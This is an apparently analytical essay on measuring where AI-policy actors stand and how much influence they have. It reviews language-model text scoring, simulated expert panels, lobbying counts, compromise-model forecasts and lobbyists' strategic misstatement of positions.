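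Much of the problem is that the prompt and the survey measured different things. The prompt asked whether the text mentioned safety risks, with 0 if it didn't, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. A hospital association that worries equally about accidents and patient privacy, but writes only about privacy, would get 0 for safety.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina then tried a second prompt, which told the model to predict the survey answers and gave it fuller definitions and three worked examples. The correlations were still only 0.046 to 0.163. They suggest that the problem goes deeper than the prompt's wording. But the second prompt still required a 0 for any topic missing from the text, and it told the model not to infer anything from the type of organisation. A prompt without those rules might do better, but its scores would depend partly on what the model associates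 with, say, business associations in general, which would defeat the purpose of reading a particular association's documents.

The gap between text and survey scores also differed by type of respondent. The researchers rescaled both sets of scores to show how each respondent compared with the others, combined the three concerns, and subtracted the survey score from the text score. The 38 business associations had the largest gap, +1.00, so relative to other respondents they seemed about one standard deviation more concerned in their texts than in their survey answers. The gap was +0.24 for individual companies, −0.15 for campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations, and −0.70 for public authorities, though there were only 15 authorities. Respondents in neighbouring countries tended to have similar gaps, but that pattern was no longer statistically significant after a correction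 for running several tests.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina treat the gaps as evidence of a pattern among kinds of institution, not as evidence that the business associations were strategically feigning concern, because writing conventions, expertise or different readings of the task could also produce them. For example, an association that comments on a proposal heading by heading will mention safety, rights and explainability whether or not its members worry about them. The survey is an imperfect measure too, since respondents may have given the answers they thought would look best.

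The study covers one model and one consultation, which closed more than a year before ChatGPT was released. It also measures concern, but a respondent can be very worried about AI and still oppose licensing. Placing a company's comments on the testing scale is more concrete, and a model might do it well. But if a model gives the same reading of a speech five times, researchers should count that as one opinion.

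In another project, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and researchers at MIT used a language model to classify more than 950 AI governance documents by the risks and industries they covered. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. The categories record what a document covers but not which side its author takes, so a bill to require licences and a bill to forbid them could fall into the same category.

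### Asking a model where an actor stands

A model can also place actors without reading any documents, using what it absorbed in training. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) revisits a method from Di Leo and colleagues (2025), who gave a model only the names of European parties. The model compares the parties two at a time, and a statistical method called Bradley-Terry finds the positions that best fit its answers:

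> Pr(A judged further right than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Here *a* and *b* are the positions of parties A and B. If the model picks A over B 73% of the time, A is about one unit further right. With 200 parties there are 19,900 pairs, far too many for a human panel to compare but easy for a model.

The resulting scale has no fixed points, so it can show that Company B wants stricter rules than Company A but not whether either accepts mandatory testing. A researcher could fix this by including invented firms with known positions, like the ones used to correct for scale-use differences. The distances between companies may still be wrong. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) argues that language models can rank parties even when they can't place them accurately on a scale. A ranking is enough to identify the strictest company but not to forecast a compromise. If a model placed the five invented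 actors at 10, 60, 65, 70 and 90, their order would be right, but their average would be 59 instead of 48.

Another risk is that a model matches Chapel Hill's placements because it learned them in training. They have been public for years, and articles and datasets have reproduced them many times. A match therefore wouldn't show that the model could place an actor nobody had placed before. No such placements exist for AI companies, so a model would have to rely on news coverage and the companies' own publicity, and would probably miss whatever an expert who had read nothing else would miss.

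It would help to test the model on documents written after its training data ends, about issues nobody has yet scored. It would also help to have the model score the same document with and without the actor's name. If the scores differ, the score with the name reflects the actor's reputation as well as the text.

*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) argues for using models when a shock disrupts the usual measurements, a situation in which their fixed training data could be useful. A human expert asked today what Anthropic wanted in June 2026 can't forget the draft bill that leaked in October, but the bill isn't in the training data of a model with a September cutoff.

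### Simulated experts

Some researchers use a language model to simulate an expert panel. They give copies of the model different professional backgrounds and collect estimates in rounds, as in a Delphi study. Most of these tests concern AI risks, not actors' positions.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) compared five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, with two human panels that had estimated how likely an attacker with AI help was to develop working malware. The simulated panel differed from one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The simulated panel must therefore have differed from the other human panel by at least 11.6 points on average, so whether its estimates were good depends on which human panel was right.

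Simulated panels also tend to disagree too little. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but they varied less. For Company A, the survey's most important finding was that two experts answered 80 and 85, which pointed to private talks or a conflict of interest. A simulated panel might have put all nine answers near 30, giving the researcher no reason to look further.

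*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) reports a less favourable result from comparing several models with six human experts on a security survey. The models rarely agreed with one another or with the humans, and in most cases their answers had no similarity to the humans'. The humans also disagreed a good deal, so the models had no consensus to match. The paper recommends using simulated experts to explore a question, not to replace people.

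Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed using AI models as simulated experts. Some participants were concerned about the limited evidence, but there was also strong interest in testing them, because human experts are scarce and expensive. The researchers warn that policymakers may trust a model's judgement less than a person's. They also see a circularity in using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems.

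The circularity is worse when models are used to measure positions, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the leading models and are also among the actors being placed. No study seems to have tested whether a company's model places that company differently than its rivals' models do, although the test would be inexpensive. Until someone runs it, researchers should treat a company's model as they would a consultant paid by that company, and report its ratings of its maker separately.

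### Combining the sources

The best argument for models is cost. In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), four models coded the politics of twelve countries in a few hours for about $15. The paper recommends using models for a first pass and sending the cases on which they disagree to human experts. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) similarly treats a model as one rater on a panel. In AI policy, sending experts only the disagreements can miss errors. If every model relies on the same press release, they may all agree on a position that the company's lobbyists contradict in private, and the case would not reach an expert.

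Some voting-advice websites similar to EUvox already combine documents, experts and the actors themselves. *Three sides of the same coin* evaluates one called euandi, which placed more than 400 parties in 28 countries over three European elections. Each party received a list of policy statements and could place itself on them, citing documents. Experts made their own placements, asked the party for more evidence where the placements differed, and made the final decision if the party didn't reply or the disagreement remained.

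The results correlated at about 0.75 with Chapel Hill's placements and at 0.43 to 0.55 with scores from manifestos. About 40% of parties took part in 2009 and 55% in the later rounds, and those that did ended up closer to Chapel Hill's placements than the other parties. The parties may have corrected the experts' mistakes, or those that took part may have been easier to place.

A version for AI policy could start with a model that drafts a position for each actor and quotes the passage that supports it. Experts would give their own numbers before seeing the draft, and the actor could then object, with documents as evidence. The survey should publish the documented position and the experts' estimate of what the company wants as separate numbers. It shouldn't seek one number that the actor and the experts both accept, as euandi does, because a company could bargain for a flattering score. Documents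 alone couldn't supply the experts' estimate if the company had told only lawmakers what it wants.

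## How can influence be measured?

A forecaster can learn from experts and documents that the Trade Association wants almost no duty to test and that the Campaign Group wants something close to a licence. To predict which of them will come closer to getting its way, the forecaster also needs to know how much influence each one has, which means estimating what lawmakers would have decided without it.

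Researchers measure influence in four main ways. They ask insiders who has influence, count the resources each actor can bargain with, compare the policy outcome with what each actor wanted, or trace one decision step by step.

### Asking insiders

The reputational method is the simplest. A researcher asks people who follow the decisions to rate the power of each actor on a list, usually from 0 to 100. The ratings can capture information that no public record contains, such as whose calls a committee chair returns.

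Insiders disagree a lot. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, reproduces the ratings that 15 informants gave the EU's then 15 member states. Luxembourg's ratings ran from 0 to 95 and Austria's from 0 to 80. Britain's had the narrowest range, from 80 to 100.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from the question, which asked informants for one score covering all policy areas and voting rules. When the Council needs unanimity, Luxembourg can block a law as easily as Germany can, but when a majority is enough, it has only a few votes. Both 0 and 95 could be sensible answers from people thinking of different laws. One score wouldn't be enough even for laws that need unanimity. Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, point out that Luxembourg largely held off common rules on capital taxes but couldn't stop the coordination of indirect taxes.

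A question about who has power over "AI policy" would have the same defect. So do forecasts about whole classes of actor, like the Council on Foreign Relations' finding on AI companies. A better question is who could change the auditor-licensing rule during this Congress.

One way to settle a disagreement about reputation is to see whose ratings produce better forecasts. Thomson and Hosli (2006), in *Who has power in the EU?*, surveyed practitioners about the power of the Commission, the Council and the Parliament. Golub reports that the 18 informants rated the Parliament's power from 44 to 100 on laws it had to approve, and from 0 to 75 on laws where the Council could ignore it. Some practitioners thought the Council dominated, while others gave the Commission and the Parliament a lot of power. Thomson and Hosli put each view into the same bargaining model as a set of weights and compared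 the forecasts with the outcomes of 162 disputes. The version in which the Council dominated was significantly more accurate. This result depends on the accuracy of the model and the positions that go into it, and errors in the positions may have favoured the Council.

The best-known reputational study in AI policy is a 2024 paper by Wei and colleagues, who interviewed 17 experts from universities, government and civil society about how industry has influence. They did not score anyone's influence. Fifteen of the experts described agenda-setting, in which companies steer policymakers towards some problems and away from others, or supply the default standards. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over what information officials see.

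These counts show which channels came to mind most often, not which ones changed the most decisions. The interviewees included no one from industry, and a lobbyist might have complained that safety campaigners set the agenda. The interviews are now mainly useful as a record of what people outside the industry believed before the federal fights of 2025 and 2026. But they raise a problem for every other method. If companies keep licensing off the agenda, there is no dispute about it to measure, and an interviewer who asks only about contested clauses will never hear of the companies' success.

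### Stakeholder grids

A campaign or ministry with no time for a panel often has one analyst rate everyone, usually on a power-interest grid, which plots actors' power against their interest in the issue. The accompanying advice is to work closely with actors who have a lot of both, keep powerful but uninterested actors satisfied, keep interested but weak ones informed, and merely monitor the rest.

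In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed a scheme with three attributes instead of two. An actor has power if it can impose its will, legitimacy if others regard its claim as proper, and urgency if the claim is pressing and matters greatly to the actor. Under their scheme, managers should pay most attention to actors with all three. An actor with power and urgency but no legitimacy is dangerous, and one with legitimacy and urgency but no power depends on others to take up its cause. Mitchell and his colleagues use "salience" to mean the attention an actor gets from managers, while political scientists use it to mean how much the actor cares.

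Both tools are useful checklists. The three-attribute scheme, for instance, reminds a planner not to ignore a weak group with a good claim. But they are poor measurements, because a small difference in a score can move an actor to another box. Suppose an analyst gives Company B 0.5 for power and 0.9 for interest. The advice is to keep the company informed if the line between low and high power is at 0.55, but to work with it closely if the line is at 0.45. The grid also omits positions, so the Government and the Trade Association could share a box although they want quite different rules.

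The Brussels ratings give an idea of how much two analysts' grids might differ. If the line between low and high power were at 50, the 15 informants would have disagreed about which side 12 of the 15 governments belonged on. They would have agreed only on Britain, Greece and Portugal. Even people who dealt with the governments professionally disagreed this much, so a planner who draws a grid alone should ask a second person to draw one independently before relying on it.

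### Counting resources

Resources are the measurable part of leverage. They include money, votes, computing power, information and access to decision makers. Counting them takes little effort, and anyone can check the result.

In the United States, lobbying money is the easiest thing to count, because lobbyists have to file reports. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a 2025 Georgetown University research poster by Veeraraghavan and Dinesh, uses these reports to total eight companies' federal lobbying spending since 2020. It also counts the bills each company lobbied on in 2024, and how many of those had titles mentioning AI, algorithms or deepfakes.

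| Company | Lobbying since 2020, $ million | Bills lobbied on in 2024 | Of these, AI in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 90.9 | 43 | 11 |
| Amazon | 84.5 | 108 | 7 |
| Google | 58.2 | 103 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 44.2 | 126 | 30 |
| Palantir | 17.3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Nvidia | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 4 | 4 |

Total spending is a weak measure of influence on AI policy. Meta spent 65 times as much as Anthropic, but most of the bills Meta lobbied on weren't about AI, and the totals start before Anthropic existed. The bill counts are a better guide to attention, although they treat a bill on chip exports or electricity for data centres as unrelated if its title doesn't mention AI. Neither column shows much about who can shape a testing rule. Anthropic spent the least of the eight companies but drafted a whole bill. Campaign spending is also a resource, and it gives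 a clue to what an actor wants.

Influence through information is hard to measure. One theory of industry capture holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) tested part of this theory by using a language model to extract every source cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations related to AI. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

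Companies therefore don't seem to overwhelm regulators with citations, at least in public comments. This is weaker evidence about information in general, because a company that describes its own test results without citing anything is counted as supplying no source, and it may gain more from what it withholds than from what it submits. Tran and colleagues also note that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

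The method's main flaw is that an actor may have a resource without being able to use it. Council votes are about as clear a resource as politics offers, yet Golub reports that governments with more votes did no better than those with fewer, or did worse, in every study comparing the two. Denmark got results closer to its wishes than France did. Researchers can also miss a resource that matters. Finke and Bailer, in *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, compared formal voting rules with pressure from financial markets during the eurozone crisis and found that market pressure was particularly relevant at the height of the crisis.

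### Comparing the result with what each actor wanted

In another approach, called preference attainment, the researcher places the final decision on the same scale as the actors' positions and measures its distance from each one. If the final testing rule is at 40, the Government is 0 points away and appears to have won outright, while Company A is 10 points away, Company B and the Trade Association are both 30, and the Campaign Group is 50.

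An actor whose wishes are close to the final decision may have been lucky. The political theorist Brian Barry called an actor lucky if it gets the decision it wants without any effort. The distance between an actor's wishes and the decision can't alone separate luck from power.

Schneider, Finke and Bailer argue that luck is unlikely to last across many decisions, so averaging over them should reveal power. Averaging helps if luck is random, but an actor that usually wants something moderate will be lucky repeatedly, because most decisions are compromises. In 35 disputes over the eurozone's budget rules between 1997 and 2013, governments whose positions were 20 points nearer the average got results about 10 points nearer what they wanted. Their voting power made no detectable difference.

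Veeraraghavan and Dinesh compared the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 with what companies had asked for, and found strong industry influence. Amazon and Google wanted federal law to replace the "patchwork" of state laws, and the plan promised to remove burdensome regulation. Meta wanted priority for open models, and the plan encouraged them. But the administration may have agreed with the companies from the start, as its earlier order to remove barriers to American AI suggests. The cases where the plan went against the companies are more informative. Google, OpenAI and Meta all wanted looser export controls, but the plan called for stricter enforcement, which is fairly good evidence that three companies with a lot of money and access couldn't get everything they asked for.

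### Tracing one decision

The most direct method is to trace a single clause through its history. The researcher collects every draft, records who asked for which change and when, and looks for evidence that would rule out other explanations. To check the sponsors' claim that feedback narrowed the FRONTIER Act's override of state laws, a researcher would look for marked-up drafts and find out whose wording survived. If an internal draft from before the first meeting with advocates already contained the narrower wording, the change can't be credited to the advocates.

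Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, did a simpler version of this for public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. Colombia's science ministry consulted the public on its AI roadmap from 29 January to 6 February 2024, received 73 responses and published the final version six days later. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had worked relevant contributions into the text, but they found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark any changes that came from the consultation. In the United States, 326 people and organisations commented on AI models with downloadable weights, but the government's report didn't show how their comments had affected it.

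Australia received 510 submissions and published a response that linked the public's concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on guardrails. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, although the government might have set up the group without the submissions.

The Colombian case also shows how comparing drafts can miss influence. The ministry had already consulted academics and industry leaders, so anyone who persuaded it then would have shaped the first draft, and their influence would not show up as a change between the two versions.

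Official records can also exaggerate influence, because an agency may cite a company's comment many times without changing the rule. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they made no change to the binding text in about two-thirds of cases. They often cited comments they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to protect the rule in court.

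The main drawback of tracing is that it takes a lot of work to learn about one decision, which may not resemble the next. It also works best where people kept records and will share them, and the actors with the most to hide are the least likely to do either.

### The compromise model

The four methods describe decisions that someone has already made or resources that someone might use. A planner who needs a forecast can combine resources, priority and position in a formula that political scientists call the compromise model:

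> forecast = sum of (resources × priority × position) ÷ sum of (resources × priority)

A weighted average of the actors' positions gives more weight to an actor that has more resources and places a higher priority on the issue. Suppose an analyst has scored the five invented actors' resources and priority from 0 to 1. Each actor's weight is its resources score times its priority score.

| Actor | Resources | Priority | Weight | Position | Weight × position | Forecast without this actor |
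|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 30 | 12.0 | 44.1 |
| Company B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 70 | 31.5 | 34.1 |
| Government | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 40 | 24.0 | 42.1 |
| Trade Association | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 10 | 5.4 | 51.8 |
| Campaign Group | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 90 | 18.0 | 36.6 |
| Total | | | 2.19 | | 90.9 | |

The forecast is 90.9 ÷ 2.19, or about 41.5. The plain average was 48, so weighting the actors moves the forecast clearly below mandatory testing with published results. The Trade Association accounts for most of the difference. It has fewer resources than Company A but cares much more about the issue, so it has a larger weight. If a tax bill distracted it and the priority it gives this issue fell to 0.1, the forecast would rise to about 50.

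The last column shows the forecast with each actor removed in turn, which gives a rough estimate of that actor's influence. Without the Trade Association the forecast would be 51.8, so the association lowers it by about 10 points. The Government has the largest weight but changes the forecast by less than a point, because its position is so close to the forecast without it. Measuring preference attainment would reverse the ranking of these two actors, because the Government's position is only 1.5 points from the forecast and the Trade Association's is 31.5 points away.

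The result also shows a weakness of the model, which has no vetoes. A Government with a veto could block a rule at 41.5, and removing the Government from the negotiations would mean no rule, not a rule at 42.1.

Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén, in *Evidence with insight*, justify the formula theoretically by explaining that it approximates the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of everyone's gains over having no deal. The argument assumes that a result twice as far from an actor's position hurts it four times as much. Under that assumption, negotiators would rather give everyone something than defeat anyone completely.

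Bargaining theory is less clear about priority. The formula assumes that caring more pulls the result towards you, but a negotiator who badly needs a deal often makes bigger concessions. Schneider, Finke and Bailer think their results on EU laws support the second view. Both may be true, because wanting a particular rule is different from wanting any rule. A company that will spend heavily to weaken a testing requirement should move the forecast towards a weaker one. If the same company badly wants a federal law to replace 50 state laws, it may accept a strict testing requirement to get one. A survey that records only a high priority can't distinguish these cases.

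### How accurate the forecasts are

The main test of the compromise model against its rivals is *Evaluating political decision-making models* (Achen, 2009), which used the first DEU data, covering 162 disputed issues from 66 proposed laws. The compromise model beat the others, including models that work through the legal procedure step by step. But according to Golub, the forecasts typically missed by 17 to 27 points, depending on the procedure, and the plain average of the positions was just as accurate. On the testing scale, 25 points separate publishing test results from letting the government suspend an AI model.

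Schneider, Finke and Bailer tested several versions of the Nash solution on the same 162 issues. The results depend a good deal on what counts as accurate.

| Forecast | Average miss, in points | Almost exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Middle (median) position | 27.2 | 33% |
| Nash solution, all actors equal | 21.0 | 20% |
| Nash solution, weighted by votes | 25.5 | 36% |
| Nash solution, adjusted for priority | 19.5 | 19% |

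Forecasts weighted by votes were exactly right most often, but some were very wrong. On an issue with only two options, 0 and 100, a forecast of 50 is always wrong by 50 points, while a forecast of 100 is either exactly right or wrong by 100. A campaign that wants to know whether a bill will contain a licence at all might prefer the version that is exactly right more often. One that wants to know roughly how strict the bill will be should use a version with a smaller average error.

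On the 35 eurozone disputes, the compromise model was again more accurate than the plain average, missing by a mean of 18.5 points compared with 20.3. That improvement of less than 2 points is small given the work of scoring every actor's power and priority.

The model's errors may come from its power scores rather than its formula. To test this, Golub kept the formula and had a computer search for the scores that best fitted the 162 outcomes. On laws that needed both the Parliament and a majority in the Council, the average error fell from 27.3 points to 19.4. But the best-fitting scores were 100 for Sweden, 95 for Ireland, and 0 for Germany, France, Italy and Britain. Small countries may have had more influence than their votes suggest, but hardly anyone would believe that the four largest had none. The search was also bound to improve the fit because it chose the scores using the same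 outcomes, and in one category it fitted 17 scores to only 12 issues.

Errors in the estimated positions can also make a wrong model look better than the correct one. Slapin's *Measurement, model testing, and legislative influence in the European Union* simulates 150 disputes between two players in which one makes a proposal and the other can only accept or reject it. It then adds random errors to the positions, to mimic expert estimates, and compares the correct model with the Nash solution. The correct model had the larger estimated effect in 77% of 1,000 simulations when the typical error was 4 points on a 100-point scale, but in under 2% when it was 8 points.

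The wrong model did better because the Nash solution is a kind of average, so errors in the two positions partly cancelled out. The correct model depended more on each player's exact position. Slapin thinks one should expect at least about 8 points of error in the EU data, and Wratil and Hobolt's comparison with filmed debates suggests the error may be larger. The compromise model may therefore have succeeded in the EU tests partly because it is less affected by measurement error.

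The same problem affects estimates of who has influence. Studies of this kind calculate the Council's position by averaging separate estimates for many governments, but they have only one estimate for the Parliament. The Parliament's position is therefore measured less precisely, so these studies tend to understate its influence. This could explain part of Thomson and Hosli's result that the Council dominates. A study of AI policy that compared the average position of ten companies with the position of one campaign group would risk the same mistake, and might wrongly conclude that campaigners have no influence.

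### A claim of 90% accuracy

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has made much stronger claims for a related model. Experts supply each actor's current position, priority and potential influence, the same three inputs as in the compromise model. His model then simulates how every pair of actors would interact. One decides whether to challenge the other, which can give in or resist, and the result of a fight depends on how much support each side expects from the other actors.

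Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, says in a Hoover Institution article that the agency tested the model on scores of issues before the events happened and found it accurate 90% of the time. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices*, Bueno de Mesquita (2011) reports a track record of more than 1,700 cases. He also admits that most of the reported assessments don't explain how they measured accuracy, so the meaning of the 90% figure is less clear than he would like.

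One critic, Green, found in Feder's own 1995 evaluation that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replies that the 90% counts forecasts that got the direction right. He says the model was exactly right about 60% of the time, twice as often as the analysts, and that it was right when the two disagreed. If he is correct, the model added precision. But the analysts' 90% suggests that the direction was usually easy to guess, so the model's famous 90% is weak evidence of its skill.

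The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research showed that political experts forecast badly, wanted open contests between forecasting methods in peer-reviewed journals. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, answers that such contests had already taken place and that he and others had published hundreds of forecasts, mostly before the outcomes were known. The EU contests give his case little support. Bueno de Mesquita's model did about as well as its rivals in a small test in 1994, but much worse than the compromise model on the 162 issues. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén attributed the earlier result to "statistical good fortune".

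He has since built a new model, which he says beats most competitors on the same EU data. It may well be better, but he tested it on outcomes that had been public for years. He also argues, reasonably, that EU lawmaking is too cooperative to suit a model designed for threats and coercion, but that leaves the 90% claim supported mainly by the CIA's cases.

### From Brussels to frontier AI

Averaging probably works in the EU because its lawmakers are used to cooperating. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén point out that governments try to agree unanimously even when a majority could impose its will, because coalitions keep changing and the majority may later need the votes of governments it could defeat today. *Decision-Making Models, Rigor and New Puzzles* (2004), a comment on the EU tests, also considers whether the models treat disputes as isolated or as part of a long series. Congress is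 less accommodating. When the Senate voted down penalties for states that regulate AI, supporters of the penalties didn't get a proportional share of the result. The averaging model probably works better for EU rules, international agreements and the drafting stage of a bipartisan bill than for a floor vote.

The EU tests could also base resource scores on the treaties, which specify how many votes each government has. OpenAI and the Campaign Group have no votes, so someone has to estimate their resources, and the forecast depends on those estimates. If all five invented actors had equal resources and kept their priorities, the forecast would rise from 41.5, well below mandatory testing with published results, to 51.5, slightly above it.

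Trade association membership also makes influence harder to measure. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as individual businesses did, and suggest that firms leave that kind of argument to their associations. If Company A pays for the Trade Association's lobbying, scoring both at full strength counts the same money twice. Cutting the association's resource score from 0.6 to 0.3 would raise the forecast to about 46.

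Thomson and Hosli could use 162 settled disputes to choose between rival sets of weights, and frontier AI has nowhere near that many. Until it does, a planner can collect resource scores separately from several people, run the forecast with each person's scores, and report the range of results. If some results are above 50 and others below it, the planner can't tell from the forecast whether companies will have to publish their test results.

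## How do actors misstate what they want, and can it be detected?

The compromise model is only as accurate as the positions entered into it, and an actor that knows this has a reason to misstate its own. Some actors exaggerate so that a compromise ends up closer to what they want. Others tell each audience what it would like to hear, or say nothing. People who follow a negotiation closely can usually report what an actor is asking for but are much worse at judging what it really wants, and no survey technique has yet solved that problem.

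### Why exaggeration pays

Suppose the Trade Association wants a rule at 30 but tells everybody it wants 10. With the same resources and priorities as before, the compromise model forecasts 46.4 if the association is honest and 41.5 if it exaggerates, so exaggerating moves the forecast almost 5 points closer to what it wants. If it said 0, the forecast would fall to 39, which is still stricter than 30, so in the model it has no reason to stop before the end of the scale.

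Company A also wants 30 and has the same incentive to say 0, while Company B and the Campaign Group have an incentive to say 100. The Government wants 40 and can get exactly that by asking for about 38. If all five answered this way, a survey would show two actors at each end of the scale and one near the middle, although the real positions were 30, 30, 40, 70 and 90. The forecast would be 40, about 6 points from the forecast based on honest answers. Exaggeration can therefore badly distort a map of the dispute while distorting the forecast much less.

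Real negotiators do more than average the positions they hear. Lawmakers who have dealt with the Trade Association for years may guess that it wants 30 when it asks for 10, and if an actor asks for too much, the others may pass a bill without it. If lawmakers see through the exaggeration completely, the rule will end up near 46, and a forecaster who entered 10 will be about 5 points too low. That error is small compared with the model's typical errors in the EU tests.

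Exaggeration also gives an actor something to trade. Arregui, Stokman and Thomson (2004), in *Bargaining in the European Union and Shifts in Actors' Policy Positions*, compared actors' positions just after the Commission introduced 28 proposals with their positions just before the EU adopted the laws. Positions shifted often, and compromise and trading explained the shifts best. In a trade, two actors who disagree about two issues each give way on the one they care about less. The Trade Association might move from 10 to 30 on testing if the Campaign Group stops opposing a federal override of state laws. If the association wanted 30 all along, it has gained a concession and given up nothing. An outsider can't distinguish this from an honest association making a sacrifice, so a shift doesn't prove that the earlier position was a bluff.

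### Different statements for different audiences

Actors who tailor their stated positions to their audience can shift them in any direction. Company A, which praises a rule at 50 in a speech and lobbies for 30, might also go along with 10 at Trade Association meetings. An expert who has heard only one of these positions can't correct for the tailoring by subtracting a fixed number of points.

Actors can easily overstate their support for a policy when nothing depends on what they say. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of ways to get honest answers that nobody can check, describes an experiment in which students voted on donating money to a public good. When the vote was hypothetical, 81% said they would vote for the donation, but only 40% did so when the money was real. A company that endorses outside audits before anyone has written a bill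 is in much the same position as the students in the hypothetical vote. It may be sincere, but its endorsement is weak evidence of what it will do about a clause that costs money.

The most useful statements for a forecast are those the actor makes to the people drafting the rule, because the drafters will react to them. These statements are hard to obtain, so researchers often have to use consultation responses instead. Business associations sounded more concerned about AI in their consultation responses than in their survey answers, but writing conventions could explain the difference as well as strategy could.

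### What silence means

Javier Arregui and Robert Thomson, who both worked on the DEU data, treat a missing position as a sign that the actor is indifferent to the outcome. In the compromise model, that amounts to leaving the actor out. If Company B says nothing and really is indifferent, the forecast is the weighted average of the other four actors' positions, 34.1. But if Company B is hiding a position of 70 and will press for it in private, the forecast is 41.5.

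König, Finke and Daimer (2005), in *Ignoring the Non-ignorables?*, argue that some actors conceal their positions. They interviewed many experts about what governments and other actors wanted from the draft EU constitution, but some positions were still missing. Their analysis suggests that actors who leaned towards the existing arrangements were hiding positions more supportive of change. Similarly, an AI company in a trade association that opposes any testing law might be willing to accept one but keep quiet to avoid a row with the other members. König and colleagues also point to France under Charles de Gaulle, which stayed away from Council meetings in 1965 because it cared strongly about what was being decided there.

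Researchers often deal with gaps by dropping the incomplete cases. König and colleagues cite a review of political science articles from 1993 to 1997, in which 94% did this and lost a third of their data on average. A more careful approach is to estimate the missing position from what similar actors say, but this fails if the position is the reason for the silence. Suppose six cloud companies say they want a rule at about 20, and two others are silent because they would accept 60 and don't want to annoy the six. The estimate for the silent two would be about 20.

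König and colleagues compared three ways of filling in missing positions, and the results differed a lot. One used statistical patterns in the rest of the data. Another assumed the actor was indifferent and placed it halfway between the existing rules and the draft. The third, based on how far actors tend to deviate from the average, was best at finding the more supportive positions that the researchers suspected actors were hiding. But the true positions were unknown, so the researchers could only check the results against their own suspicions.

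Evidence about priority can help separate the two readings. A company that reports lobbying on a bill but publishes no view of it probably isn't indifferent. The sample survey question about Company A should also include the option "It has a position but is keeping it private."

### Can experts see through it?

In an experiment, the DEU interviewers asked 15 experts to separate actors' real preferences from their opening positions, and none could do so systematically. The sample is small, and an expert who cannot do this in general may still know one actor's real preference on one issue. But specialists in EU negotiations are about as well placed to judge as outsiders can be, so there is no reason to expect a panel on AI policy to do better.

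Placement surveys therefore mostly measure stated positions, even when they ask what actors really want. Stated positions are enough for forecasting bargaining, because the compromise model, as Arregui and colleagues describe it, uses actors' *initial* positions, and the forecaster doesn't need to know what anyone secretly wants. They are weak evidence for claims about motives, such as the claim that a company's support for audits is insincere. Question 3 in the sample form asks which rule Company A would choose if it alone could decide. Most answers will be guesses, but the question is still worth asking because an occasional expert may have seen an internal memo.

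### Getting closer to the underlying preference

Confidential interviews help most with tailoring, because they remove the public audience. A company official who has to defend a position in the press may admit in private that it is a bargaining move. Confidentiality helps much less with exaggeration, because a lobbyist who knows lawmakers will read the published scores has as much reason to say 10 to a researcher as to a senator, and her name won't be attached to the answer.

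Rivals and former staff have different incentives. The Campaign Group's lobbyist may have spent months working out what the Trade Association would settle for, but she may also want lawmakers to think the association is extreme. Former employees know what leaders said internally, but they may be bound by confidentiality agreements, hold a grudge or be a year out of date. If a rival and a former employee who have never met each other both say 30 while the association says 10, that is reasonable evidence of exaggeration.

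Researchers can also ask for the least favourable rule that an actor would accept. Junge and König (2007), in *What's Wrong With EU Spatial Analysis?*, describe models in which governments accept any proposal closer to their preferred point than the result of no deal is. Suppose that 0 on the scale means no legal duty to test, and that this is the result of no deal. A Trade Association that wants 30 should then accept anything up to 60. If it claims to want 10, it should refuse anything above 20. The 20-point lie about what it wants becomes a 40-point gap in what it should accept, which experts may notice more easily. If most experts expect the association to accept a rule at 50, they have reason to doubt that it wants 10.

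This question has problems too, because negotiators guard their limit more carefully than any other number, and an association that wants to replace strict state laws might accept 50 even if it really wants 10. The effort is still probably worthwhile. In 1,000 simulated EU decisions, Junge and König found that mistakes in describing actors' preferences, such as ignoring their priorities, changed the forecasts more than mistakes about the procedure did, though they didn't simulate actors who lie.

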